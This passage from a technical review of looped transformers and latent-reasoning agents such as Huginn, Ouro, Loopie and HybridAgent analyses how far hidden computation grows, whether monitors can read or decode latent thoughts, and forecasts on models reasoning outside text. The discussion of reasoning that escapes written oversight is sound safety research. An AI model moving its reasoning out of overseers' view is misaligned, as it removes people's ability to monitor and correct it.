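| Loops | ARC-Easy (%) | ARC-Challenge (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.9 | 24.1 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 23.0 | 23.3 |
| 8 | 66.1 | 32.5 | 24.9 |
| 16 | 68.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 |
| 32 | 69.9 | 38.2 | 31.4 |

Easy questions need few loops, while harder ones keep benefiting from more. The useful number of loops also depends on how much context the prompt provides. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, but after about 32 loops when it had 25 to 50 examples.

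On GSM8K, a set of primary-school math word problems, Huginn scored 0% with one loop and 42% with 32. A version with averaged weights reached 47% at 64 loops. Geiping and colleagues also trained a matching model that runs its middle layers only once. After 180 billion training tokens, that model scored 2% and Huginn scored 10%. But Huginn did far more computation on each token, so the comparison doesn't establish that looping was the best use of that computation. OLMo 2, a conventional model with 7 billion parameters, trained on five times as much text as Huginn, scored 66%.

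Huginn's 42% score also depended on written steps. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested the model on GSM8K with its written reasoning suppressed and found that adding loops fell far short of making up the lost accuracy. It also found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning in the hidden states, although its method could have missed it. Huginn's hidden computation therefore supplements written reasoning rather than replacing it.

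### Sharing cached states between loops

Each loop normally keeps its own attention cache, so 32 loops store 32 sets of entries. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn could share a few cache slots among all its loops without retraining. With $k$ slots, loop $i$ reads and writes slot $i \bmod k$, so later loops overwrite the entries of earlier ones. Using four slots cut the cache for the 32 loops to an eighth of its usual size. The model then scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation marked out of ten, compared with 5.63 for the standard version.

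Sharing cache slots also lets hidden computation continue from one token to the next. If Huginn uses 32 loops and four slots, loop 29 is the last to write to slot 1. The next token's first loop then reads from that slot a result that took 29 loops to compute. The longest hidden chain therefore grows by 28 loops, or 112 layers, with every token, and exceeds 11,000 layers after 100 tokens. With separate caches, the first loop can read only what the first loop computed for earlier tokens, so the chain stays at 132 layers however long the text gets.

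Huginn can also start each token from the previous token's final state instead of from noise. This carries the whole hidden state forward directly and saved one or two loops per token.

Neither option shows that Huginn reasons across tokens in this way. It was trained with separate caches and fresh noise, so it never learned to pass information between tokens this way. To teach a model to use the channel, a developer would have to train with it switched on. Training text would then have to be processed one token at a time, without the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train. Still, an engineer could open the channel just by turning on cache sharing to save memory.

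### Ouro and Loopie: larger runs, fewer loops

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) introduced Ouro, two models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn, and run their whole stack of layers four times. The paper reports that they match conventional models with up to 12 billion parameters. It attributes this to the models using knowledge better, since looping did not help them store more of it.

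That result is less surprising given how much computation Ouro uses. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Loop the Loopies!* that running 2.6 billion parameters four times takes as much computation as running 10.4 billion once. Ouro therefore roughly matched models that use the same amount of computation per token. It needs much less memory for its weights, but no less computation to train. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a later paper on training recipes, reports that Ouro's developers ran a small study in which a deeper conventional model beat the looped one at equal computation.

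Gao and colleagues, at IQuest Research, set out to beat that kind of baseline. Their model, Loopie, is a mixture of experts, which means that each token uses only a fraction of the stored weights. It has 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active for any token. They arrived at the design as follows:

1. They started from a conventional design like Alibaba's Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active), 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.
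2. They halved the layers to 24 and ran each one twice, which keeps the computation the same but roughly halves the intermediate results a chip must hold during training.
3. They used the freed memory to put twice as much text through each chip at once, which made training more efficient.
4. They spent the time saved on a bigger model, with 27 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers.

Loopie runs each layer twice in a row before moving to the next, while Huginn and Ouro run a whole block of layers and then repeat it. In a smaller version of Loopie, repeating each layer did slightly worse than repeating the whole block at first, but overtook it after about 1.2 trillion training tokens.

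The team trained Loopie and the conventional 30-billion-parameter design on 800 billion tokens each. Loopie trailed on the average of eight benchmarks until about 600 billion tokens, then stayed ahead. It also beat the conventional design at all four smaller sizes tested, where the baselines had 0.15 to 1 billion active parameters.

The two sides of this comparison are equal in training time, not in the number of operations. Loopie performs about 1.42 times as many operations per token:

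$$\frac{27 \times 2 \times 2304^2}{48 \times 2048^2} \approx 1.42$$

The looped model keeps pace only because its chips work more efficiently. That helps a developer who pays by the chip-hour, but the gain depends on the hardware and doesn't show whether computation is better used to repeat existing layers or to add new ones.

| Model | Parameters | Loops | Layers run per token | Training tokens | Approximate opaque serial depth |
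|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 32 (average) | 132 | 0.8 trillion | 10,700 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 4 | 192 | 7.7 trillion | 14,000 |
| Loopie | 20 billion (2 billion active) | 2 | 54 | 5.5 trillion | 4,200 |

The last column applies Redwood Research's formula to a text of 4,096 tokens, with separate caches for each loop. Loopie's token count adds up its three main stages of training. (The paper's overview gives a higher figure for the first stage than its detailed account does.)

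Ouro loops an eighth as many times as Huginn but runs more layers in total, because it repeats all 48 of its layers while Huginn repeats only four. Loop counts alone therefore exaggerate how much hidden computation has shrunk. Loopie, however, is shallow, with an opaque depth only about 19% above that of the conventional model it was built to beat.

Loopie, the largest open looped model, also still reasons in text. After pretraining, Gao and colleagues gave it the same kind of training as ordinary reasoning models. They trained it on 2 trillion tokens of instructions, worked reasoning, code and tool use, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics, partly to make its written reasoning more reliable.

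### Why training breaks down at high loop counts

As in HRM-Text, repeating layers can make the hidden state grow out of control. Separate layers add largely unrelated vectors to it, which partly cancel, so the total from $L$ layers grows roughly as $\sqrt{L}$. A looped layer adds similar vectors on every pass, so the total grows in proportion to the number of loops. For example, 64 contributions of size 1 add up to about 8 with separate layers and up to 64 with a looped layer.

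*Loop-μP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, works out the correction, which is to divide each addition by the number of loops. This keeps the total steady and lets developers find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on one with more loops, which worked for up to 8 loops and 384 executed layers. Without the correction, the best learning rate shifts whenever the loop count changes. Ouro's developers lacked the resources to search for it. According to *Loop-μP*, they chose a cautious rate and reduced the number of loops after seeing sudden jumps in the training error. Training problems were therefore part of the reason Ouro uses four loops.

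Shared weights also amplify each training step. The learning signal for a shared weight combines contributions from all $R$ loops, and the resulting change then acts in all $R$ loops. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLoop*, show that the effect can be $R$ times larger than in an ordinary network of the same depth. Their condition for stable training is that

$$M\,\kappa_R \left(\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

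must stay bounded as loops increase. $M$ counts the attention and feed-forward steps, $\beta$ sets the initial size of what each step adds, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the existing state carries over. The factor $\kappa_R$ measures how far the loops push in the same direction, and can be as large as $R$. To allow for the worst case, DeepLoop shrinks $\beta/\alpha$ from $1/(2\sqrt{N})$, the usual choice for a network that runs $N$ layers, to $1/(4N)$. At 48 layers, that makes it about 14 times smaller. In models the size of GPT-2, the change made little difference with one loop and lowered the error at every higher loop count tested. Li and colleagues also extend the analysis to HRM, counting only the updates that the learning signal passes through.

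A third source of trouble is the step that carries the hidden state from one loop to the next. Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write a loop as

$$h_{t+1} = A h_t + B e + \mathcal{R}(h_t, e)$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ stands for the transformer layers. If $A$ were a single number, 1.1 would multiply the old state by 21 over 32 loops, while 0.9 would shrink it to 3% of its size. Huginn's design lets training choose $A$ freely, and in Prairie and colleagues' tests the runs that failed were those in which $A$ grew too large. Parcae restricts $A$ so that the old state always shrinks. An unmodified looped model trained successfully at only the lowest of five learning rates, and one with extra normalisation at the lowest two. Parcae trained at all five.

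The clearest evidence of where ordinary looping starts to degrade comes from *Simply Stabilizing the Loop via Fully Looped Transformer* (2026). In 2,000-step test runs, a model with nine loops had a higher training error than one with six for most of the run. The paper's stabilised design ran smoothly with 12 loops. An AI-written literature summary in Arike's *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) gives the model's size as 318 million parameters and reports that quality was already falling between three and six loops. The summary calls the nine-loop result a collapse, but the original paper describes a persistent gap in the test runs, with no immediate collapse.

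These remedies worked on models with at most 1.3 billion parameters. Huginn's failures appeared only when its developers moved from small models to a large one, so the remedies may need changing again at frontier scale.

### What a loop buys

Looping saves weights but not computation. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much a model loses by reusing a block instead of adding new ones. They trained 116 models with one, two, four or eight loops, keeping the number of executed layers at 20, and fitted a formula for the size of ordinary model that would do equally well on the same text:

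$$N_{\text{effective}} = N_{\text{once}} + r^{0.46} \times N_{\text{looped}}$$

$N_{\text{once}}$ counts the parameters that run once per token, and $N_{\text{looped}}$ counts those in the block that runs $r$ times. An exponent of 1 would mean that repeating a block helps as much as adding new ones, and an exponent of 0 would mean that repeating it doesn't help at all.

Take an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters, or 50 million per layer. A looped version with the same amount of computation has two entry layers, four middle layers that run four times, and two exit layers:

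- It stores eight layers, or 400 million parameters. A small connecting layer brings this to about 410 million.
- Four loops multiply the value of the middle block by $4^{0.46}$, or 1.89.
- The model is therefore worth 4 + 1.89 × 4 = 11.6 ordinary layers, or about 580 million parameters.

Looping helps a lot when a developer has room for only 410 million parameters, but it is the worse choice under a fixed computing budget, because the same budget would train the full 1-billion-parameter model.

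Such a multiplier doesn't account for the extra computation that looping requires. A commenter on Arike's post used the value for two loops, 1.38, to suggest that a looped model with 7.25 trillion parameters could perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. If the whole model loops, it would do as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 14.5 trillion parameters, 45% more than the model it is supposed to match. If only the middle layers loop, as in the models that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, the multiplier for the whole model is about 1.25. The formula also comes from models with roughly 1 billion parameters or fewer.

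The exponent depends on the training method. Truncated backpropagation, which Huginn uses, lowered it to 0.38. Each loop was worth less, but the models still reached a lower error because the saved computation allowed training on more text. Hyperconnections, which keep two parallel streams of hidden state between loops, raised the exponent to 0.65. At that value, the looped model in the example would be worth about 690 million parameters.

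Looping does better in a mixture of experts, where a developer can add parameters with little extra computation. *SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University and ByteDance, uses this to match looped and unlooped models on computation per token, total parameters and cache size. In one comparison, the looped model ran the middle six of its 12 layers twice. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed its vectors from 1,280 to 1,056 numbers, then raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Across models of up to 54 billion parameters, looping cut the training computation needed to reach a given error by 6.8% to 18%. The gain was largest on code and grew with longer texts and more worked examples, much as Huginn used more loops when given more text.

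So the two studies agree more than they seem to. The looped model loses parameters in Schwethelm and colleagues' comparison, which counts against it, while SMELT restores them. Since many frontier models are mixtures of experts, SMELT is the better guide to what their developers could gain. The saving rose with training compute, but frontier runs use many thousands of times more compute than the largest run in the study. Even one step beyond the measured range, at 10²² operations, the estimated saving is about 20% to 24%, with error margins that reach zero in two of three cases.

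The resources needed to run a looped model depend on what the loops replace. Schwethelm and colleagues calculated them for a 1.1-billion-parameter model holding conversations of about 4,000 tokens on a chip with 80 GB of memory.

| Design | Layers run | Weights (GB) | Billions of operations per token | Cache per conversation (GB) | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 20 | 2.55 | 3.1 | 0.71 | 105 |
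| Eight loops, same layers run | 20 | 0.98 | 3.3 | 0.71 | 108 |
| Eight loops, same parameters | 132 | 2.57 | 20.0 | 4.71 | 16 |

Cutting the weights by more than 60% makes room for only three more conversations, because the cache takes up most of the memory. Having fewer weights helps more on a phone, which serves one person and has little memory. Fewer weights also mean less traffic between chips during training. Each of Huginn's chips could hold the whole model, so the team didn't have to split it across several.

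*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop added to an existing model is another full pass through the block, which multiplies the waiting time and, in standard systems, the size of the cache. Extra chips can't remove the wait, because each loop needs the result of the one before. As with HRM-Text, the model has to write fewer tokens to make up for the extra work on each one. The comparisons at equal training compute use prediction error and short benchmarks, so they don't show whether loops shorten the written reasoning enough to offset that work.

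The savings of 50% to 90% that press reports credit to looping match research figures for stored parameters, not computation. The lower end fits Parcae, whose model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on a set of benchmarks where an ordinary model with 1.3 billion scored 25.4. The upper end fits Ouro, whose models have 2.6 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, 78% and 88% fewer than the 12 billion of the models they are compared with. The phrase "a computation load equivalent to 50 billion parameters" in Huginn's paper describes how much work the model does, not how well it performs, so it isn't evidence of a 93% saving. When researchers hold computation equal, the best savings are closer to SMELT's 7% to 18%.

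### Why loop counts have fallen

The simplest explanation is that a few loops are the most efficient choice. *SMELT* tested one to four loops with equal compute, narrowing the model to offset the extra passes.

| Loops | Prediction error (lower is better) | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.945 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 1.926 | 27.6 |
| 3 | 1.939 | 27.2 |
| 4 | 1.936 | 27.3 |

Gao and colleagues also found that the second loop gave the largest benefit and that returns fell quickly after it. The exponent of 0.46 also suggests diminishing returns, because the compute a block uses rises in proportion to the number of loops while its value rises much more slowly. But the SMELT test used only one training run per model, at a small size, and all three looped versions beat the ordinary one. It is decent evidence against using dozens of loops, but only weak evidence that exactly two is best.

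Other results suggest that training methods are keeping the best loop count low. Ouro's developers reduced their loop count because of instability, and hyperconnections made each loop considerably more useful. *Looping Beyond Twice* (October 2026) reports that an improved recipe made four loops better than two or three at nearly equal computation, and that training stayed stable with 12 loops. Its models are mixtures of experts, like SMELT's, and have up to about 1.7 billion parameters. If the result holds at larger sizes, the preference for two loops was partly due to the training recipes in use that summer.

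Prairie and colleagues found that the best loop count rises with the training budget. For a model with 140 million parameters, it went from 2 to 10 as the budget grew 64-fold. But they held the model's size fixed, so the only other way to use more computation was to train on more text. A frontier developer can usually make the model larger instead, so the result applies best to models that have to fit on a small device.

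Three models from different groups are also weak evidence of a trend. Huginn's developers wanted to show that a model could use more computation at test time, whereas Loopie's wanted the best model for a fixed training budget, and those aims favour different loop counts.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Better training could plausibly make four to eight loops normal. Getting to hundreds would take a much bigger change, at least if the goal is to lower prediction error. Even with the improved exponent of 0.65, looping a block 100 times would be about as effective as using 20 different blocks, but would take as much compute as using 100. Reasoning could be an exception. Schwethelm and colleagues cite earlier work in which looped models had higher prediction error than ordinary models given the same compute, but matched or beat them on reasoning tests. Their own looped models showed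 no consistent difference on mathematics or reasoning, perhaps because they were too small.

Arike raises the possibility that a developer could save compute by training with few loops and then increase the number after training. Huginn can run 64 loops, but its training occasionally included very high loop counts. Parcae models stopped improving at about the average number of loops used in their training, and Mimir, the hierarchical language model, failed when its developers added a single slow cycle. On this evidence, developers who want much deeper hidden computation will have to include it in training, which takes more compute.

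## Hybrid Reasoning Agents: latent thinking in models that use tools

Unlike a looped transformer, a model with recurrence over the sequence can reason for many steps without writing a token. An agent can't work this way all the time, because search engines and Python interpreters need text input. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (Zou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes HybridAgent, a model that does part of its thinking in hidden states and writes text when it calls a tool or gives an answer. The team, from Stanford, Together AI, the University of Illinois and Meta, tested it on web research and other agentic tasks as well as on mathematics.

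### Switching between words and vectors

The idea of feeding hidden states back as inputs comes from Coconut (Hao et al., 2024). Its training starts with written solutions and replaces their steps with latent ones in stages.

A pretrained model expects its inputs to look like word vectors, however, and final hidden states don't. HybridAgent therefore converts each one with a small network called HybridLink:

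$$e_{t+1} = h_t + W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the final hidden state, $e_{t+1}$ is the next input, $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a version with 14 billion parameters scored 88.2% with this conversion and 71.4% when it reused the raw hidden states.

HybridAgent answers a question as follows:

1. It writes text like any language model until it produces a special marker that opens the latent mode.
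2. At each latent step, it converts its final hidden state and takes the result as its next input, without choosing a token.
3. The software compares each converted vector with the vectors of all the tokens in the vocabulary. When the closest one is the closing marker, the model returns to text. Each latent span lasts between 16 and 256 steps.
4. If the model writes a tool call, the software runs it and adds the result to the context.

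The attention cache keeps the results of the latent steps along with the text and tool outputs, so the model can still use them many turns later. In one of the paper's examples, the agent had to find the equation of a circle after reflection in a point. It wrote out its plan, substituted the coordinates in latent mode, wrote that it would expand the equation, and expanded it in latent mode. It then wrote a Python program to check the result. When the program failed, the agent read the error message and added the missing import.

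This design allows very long hidden computations. The 14B model has 40 layers, so Redwood Research's approximation gives an opaque serial depth of about 3,300 for one forward pass. The model averaged 183 latent steps on a set of mathematics problems, for a total depth of about 600,000, or 35 times the maximum for open models that reason in writing. The written passages between latent spans don't reset the count, because later latent steps can build on the cached results of earlier ones.

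### Why hidden states are slow to train

In pretraining, the whole text is available from the start. A transformer can therefore process every position at the same time, one layer after another. A 60-layer model needs 60 stages of sequential computation for a text of 4,000 tokens, the same as for a text of ten. If each input is the final hidden state from the position before, the model has to finish all 60 layers at one position before it can begin the next, and the 4,000 tokens take 240,000 stages. The amount of arithmetic barely changes, but most of the hardware sits idle. (Looping over depth is much milder, since running the stack four times takes 240 stages.)

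Developers can keep the chips busy by processing more texts at once, but beyond a certain batch size, extra texts add little to what the model learns from each update. Developers also want to finish training within a few months, and a model that takes much longer to process each text will get through fewer updates in that time.

HybridAgent avoids most of this cost by starting from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, which Alibaba had pretrained in the ordinary way. Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) had already tried using reinforcement learning to add latent reasoning to existing models in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. Zou and colleagues use supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, and arrange both so that the hardware can process a whole transcript in parallel.

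The supervised stage used 54,000 transcripts of agents at work. OpenAI models labelled each reasoning step as routine or important. Routine steps that the base model predicted with low uncertainty became latent, while tool calls and key decisions stayed in text. Another language model then read each transcript with the latent steps hidden and restored to text any that a reader would need to follow the agent's decisions.

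The training target for each latent step is the vector of the word it replaces. In the first pass, the model reads the original transcript, and HybridLink predicts all the latent vectors at once. In the second pass, those predictions replace the words, and the model learns to continue from them. This raised the 14B model's score on MATH500 from 73.8% to 84.2%. Training still only approximates actual use, because each prediction in the first pass follows real words, whereas in use the model can take up to 256 latent steps in a row.

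Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. It normally raises the probability of tokens that led to good results, but a latent step has no probability, since the model computes it without sampling. The team's solution is to count only the written tokens that the model sampled, $w_1$ to $w_K$. The probability of a whole attempt is then

$$P(\text{attempt}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(w_k \mid c_k)$$

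where $c_k$ is everything that came before token $w_k$, including the question and the latent steps. The software records the latent vectors during each attempt and feeds them back in when it updates the weights. Because it already has every vector, it doesn't need to compute them in order again.

The drawback is that the recorded vectors stay fixed during the update, so no learning signal passes through them to the steps that produced them. Training can directly teach the model when to think in latent mode and how to use the results, but it improves the latent thoughts only indirectly. The same text also always leads to the same latent continuation, so training can't compare alternatives. The share of latent steps still grew during this stage, although the reward didn't favour them.

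### Scores against written reasoning

Zou and colleagues trained text-only agents from the same base models and data, using two reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ARPO. GRPO compares several attempts at the same question, and ARPO adapts that approach to tool use. The table shows the percentage of questions the 8B models answered correctly.

| Benchmark | Content | Coconut | Text agent (GRPO) | Text agent (ARPO) | HybridAgent |
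|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 13.1 | 36.3 | 37.1 | 39.2 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 51.4 | 82.0 | 82.8 | 84.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 26.8 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| GAIA | Tasks for a general assistant | 3.9 | 32.0 | 38.8 | 43.7 |
| WebWalker | Finding facts across web pages | 0.5 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 42.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 1.2 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 14.4 |
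| DeepSearchQA | Complete answers from many sources | 1.7 | 17.3 | 18.0 | 20.0 |

HybridAgent's lead of about two points in mathematics is within the margin of error, which averages 3.8 points. On the agentic tasks the margin is 1.7 points, and the leads on GAIA, WebWalker and Humanity's Last Exam clearly exceed it. These results show, as Coconut's did not, that latent thinking is compatible with good tool use, at least in small models.

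The contribution of latent thinking to the lead is less certain. The reward included a bonus of 0.1 for using both the search engine and Python. Without the bonus, HybridAgent's GAIA score fell to 38.8%, the same as ARPO's. If the text agents trained without it, the bonus could explain the whole difference on GAIA, but not on WebWalker, where HybridAgent still scored 41.0% without the bonus. The mathematics and web research results come from separately trained versions, so no single model achieved them all.

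The 14B version scored 52.4% on GAIA, ahead of the much larger Kimi-K3 (41.7%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (37.9%). On Humanity's Last Exam, its score was about half of Kimi-K3's. It's hard to draw conclusions from either comparison, because the paper specifies equal tools and budgets for agents built on Qwen3, but not for the commercial models.

### Where the savings come from

The paper reports a speedup over text agents of 1.8 to 2.6 times in its abstract and 2.1 times in its main text. The largest claimed saving is for the 4B model, where the estimated computation needed to generate an answer falls 3.7-fold, from 51.2 to 13.9 trillion operations per question. At the chip prices that Zou and colleagues assume, a million questions would cost $98 instead of $359. The estimate leaves out reading the prompt, attention over long contexts and running the tools. The team also did not test the 4B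 model on the agentic benchmarks.

A latent step takes a full forward pass, just as a written token does, so HybridAgent can save much computation only by taking fewer steps. The paper's figures for this differ widely. The middle column below shows the total number of written and latent steps on the 560 mathematics problems that the team used to test monitoring.

| Model | Fewer steps, main comparison | Fewer steps, monitoring problems | Less estimated computation |
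|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 35% | not reported | 73% |
| 8B | 52% | 21% | 72% |
| 14B | 54% | 6% | 62% |

Taking 35% fewer steps would give about a 1.5-fold saving, so the 3.7-fold saving must come from other runs, in which the text agent wrote much more. On the monitoring problems, the 14B agent took 467 steps to the text agent's 497, which is almost no saving. The comparison also leaves out a text agent trained to write briefly, which might save almost as much, since each latent step learned to imitate one word.

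### Reading the latent thoughts

Zou and colleagues turn latent thoughts into text by replacing each vector with the closest word in the vocabulary. They describe the latent mode as transparent based on two scores measured on 200 questions. Readability is the average similarity between the latent vectors and their closest words, which they compare with the similarity for random vectors. Context specificity is the number of words the decoded text shares with its own question, divided by the average number it shares with other questions from the same benchmark.

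Neither score measures whether the decoded text is faithful to the calculation in the vectors. Training pushed the vectors towards word vectors, so high readability is partly a result of training. A decoded passage can also repeat the words of the question while the vectors carry some other calculation. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is looking for the discoverer of Wien's displacement law, Wilhelm Wien. The decoded thoughts refer to a "distance law" and to "William Wien", but the written text that follows gives the right name.

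Another experiment is more informative, though the team ran it to test whether the model relies on its latent thoughts. They altered the vectors while the model solved MATH500 problems.

| Change to the latent thoughts | 8B (%) | 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 | 88.2 |
| Each vector replaced by its closest word | 82.6 | 87.2 |
| Latent mode blocked | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| Vectors shuffled within each span | 73.2 | 76.4 |
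| Vectors taken from a different problem | 44.8 | 48.6 |
| Vectors replaced by random words | 41.2 | 44.6 |

The model clearly uses its latent thoughts, since replacing them with those from another problem nearly halves its score. But replacing every vector with its closest word lowers the score by only one or two points, so the decoded words contain nearly everything in the vectors that matters for these problems. This is good evidence for the readout, at least on ordinary mathematics, and stronger evidence than the two scores.

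This result also weakens the case for latent reasoning. A hidden state can hold about a thousand times as much information as a token, yet HybridAgent gets almost no benefit from the extra capacity. When each vector is replaced with its closest word, every step passes through a known word, and the chain of hidden computation shrinks to roughly one forward pass. A developer could get a readable record of this model's thinking by giving up a point or two of accuracy. A model that learned to use more of each vector might do better, but the closest words would then reveal less of its thinking.

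The team also tested whether another model could monitor the agent from its written text alone, with the latent spans hidden. The monitor had to predict whether the final answer was right, and was scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model, scored 0.860 for the 14B HybridAgent and 0.818 for the text agent. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.989 and 0.990. Both monitors did at least nearly as well on the HybridAgent as on the text agent, with about half as much text to read.

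However, a wrong answer is easier to detect than a bad intention, because a strong monitor can solve the problem itself and an agent has no reason to hide an arithmetic mistake. None of the tests involved an agent that cheated or pursued a hidden goal. The supervised examples kept important steps in text, but later reinforcement learning moved more of the thinking into latent mode and did not reward the model for keeping those steps visible. Tools that translate hidden states into language could help detect cheating or hidden goals, but they would need their own tests.

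HybridAgent's latent mode replaced only part of the written chain of thought, mainly the steps that were already predictable to the base model. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning*, another paper from 2026, similarly uses latent reasoning for routine turns and a written chain of thought for harder ones. Neither system is yet designed to move the hardest reasoning out of the text.

### Arguments for and against a switch

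Rauno Arike's *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* lists reasons why frontier developers might or might not move to latent reasoning. The arguments for moving include that text discards information, that a model able to reason in both hidden states and text can do everything a text reasoner can, and that some people seem to think without words. It may also be easier to train a good reasoning procedure into the weights than to train a model to produce it as a string of tokens, and many researchers are working on latent reasoning.

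However, models learn from text and produce text, so language may also be a convenient medium for their thoughts. Most people rely on words for difficult thinking. Researchers have tried for 30 years to make recurrent language models competitive, and sequential training is slow. Besides its value for safety, written reasoning helps developers and customers debug models and catch misuse.

Arike's most interesting argument for a switch is based on the growing share of computation used after pretraining. Pretraining used to take about a hundred times as much computation as later training, but xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 implied that the two had taken about equal amounts. In reinforcement learning, a model already has to generate its attempts one token at a time, and the reward usually comes at the end, so sequential hidden states add much less delay than they do in pretraining. As reinforcement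 learning takes up more of the total computation, the difficulty of training these models in parallel affects a smaller share of it.

HybridAgent supports this argument. Zou and colleagues added latent reasoning after pretraining, using 54,000 supervised examples and about 13,000 reinforcement learning problems. They used recorded vectors to keep the updates parallel. But reinforcement learning has also made written reasoning much better, and frontier developers have so far spent their growing budgets mostly on written reasoning. Cheaper training for latent reasoners helps only if they outperform text reasoners trained for the same money.

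Some of Arike's evidence is out of date. Researchers have now successfully trained looped models with tens of billions of parameters, and GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth. But those models still write a token after a few loops, so they don't count as neuralese under Arike's definition. Recurrence along the sequence does count, but at 14 billion parameters it is still far below frontier scale.

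Many developers hide their models' reasoning from customers so that competitors can't copy it, but Zou and colleagues cite a 2026 study that recovered such hidden text word for word. Latent thoughts like HybridAgent's would leave no text to steal, and the developer could still decode them. If that proves reliable, protecting trade secrets becomes a reason to adopt latent reasoning, whereas Arike counted business interests as a reason to keep text.

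### Roger's threshold

Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* is a question for a betting market, although people often cite him for the opposite forecast. A system "primarily uses text" if it meets two conditions. First, while the system produces an answer, information never passes through more than 100,000 serial operations without taking a form that at least some people can understand, such as words. Second, the whole answer takes at least a million operations. Only heavy operations such as matrix multiplications count, at four per transformer layer, so the numbers are much smaller than those for opaque serial depth.

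Arike finds this limit too generous, since one forward pass of a current model takes at most about 500 such operations, and lowers it to 10,000. By Roger's count, the 14B version of HybridAgent performs 160 operations per pass, so its average of 183 latent steps takes about 29,000 operations. That is within Roger's limit but well above Arike's. Whole answers to these problems take only about 75,000 operations, too few to meet Roger's second condition. The model would exceed Roger's limit after 625 latent steps, which a long agentic task could well require. A looped model with 100 layers would need about 250 loops per token to exceed Roger's limit and about 25 to exceed Arike's, while the largest open looped models use two to four.

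In an older essay, *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, Roger estimates that if AGI arrives before 2030, there is about a 20% chance that three claims are all true: the first AGIs will be built around language models, these models won't be able to find a plan to defeat humanity in one forward pass, and they will solve complex tasks by writing English text. The last claim alone must be at least as likely as all three together, so the 20% figure is not a prediction that latent reasoning will replace text.

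The essay argues that choosing a token is useful in itself, because it keeps the important information, removes noise and commits the model to one line of reasoning. It also keeps the model's inputs close to what it saw in pretraining. To use a richer channel, the model would have to develop new circuits with only sparse rewards to guide it. HybridAgent fits this account quite well, since its latent mode works best when the vectors resemble words and loses little when they become words. Roger also wrote that the forecast would most likely be overturned by reinforcement learning powerful enough to build a better language than English.

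So far, Roger seems to have been right on the main point. When writing the essay, Roger had seen no convincing case of a language model doing well on tasks that take an experienced person more than a minute of sequential thought. Models now do work that takes people many hours, mostly by writing out their reasoning.

The betting question, which is still open, concerns the first AI system that speeds up AI progress thirtyfold compared with people assisted only by the AI of 2020. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found in its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. That is far below thirtyfold, though the two baselines differ. A copy of the market page shows a 47% chance that such a system will primarily use text, apparently based on only about ten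 traders. Arike gives text slightly better odds, without claiming much confidence.

### What a replacement has to match

Frontier agents can complete far longer tasks than those in HybridAgent's tests. In November 2026, METR reported that public models reach a time horizon of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. Lee (2026) gave earlier values of about three hours for GPT-5 and twelve for Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, although the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours.

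*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published the same month as METR's report, objects that such tasks are tidier than real work and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons. That may well be right, but a replacement would be no easier, because a latent reasoner would face the same messy work. The standard is also rising. *METR Time Horizons* estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, though it expected slower growth once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. A latent design that takes a year to scale up would have to match the text agents available by then.

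HybridAgent was limited to ten tool calls per question and 24,000 steps, and most of its tasks ended in a short answer that a program or a language model could check. Nobody has published a time horizon for it. A 27-hour software task would require an agent to track decisions over far more steps, recover from its mistakes, and notice when an early assumption was wrong.

Latent thoughts also have a practical weakness on long tasks. When a text agent fills its context window, it can write a summary and continue from that in a new context, or pass the summary to a different model. HybridAgent's latent thoughts exist only in the attention cache of one model, and its software has to keep that cache intact through every tool call. Standard systems for training and running language models couldn't do this, so Zou and colleagues had to extend them. Their agent can still write notes, but anything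 it leaves out of them is lost when the cache is discarded.

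## GPT-6 Astra: recurrent depth in a frontier model

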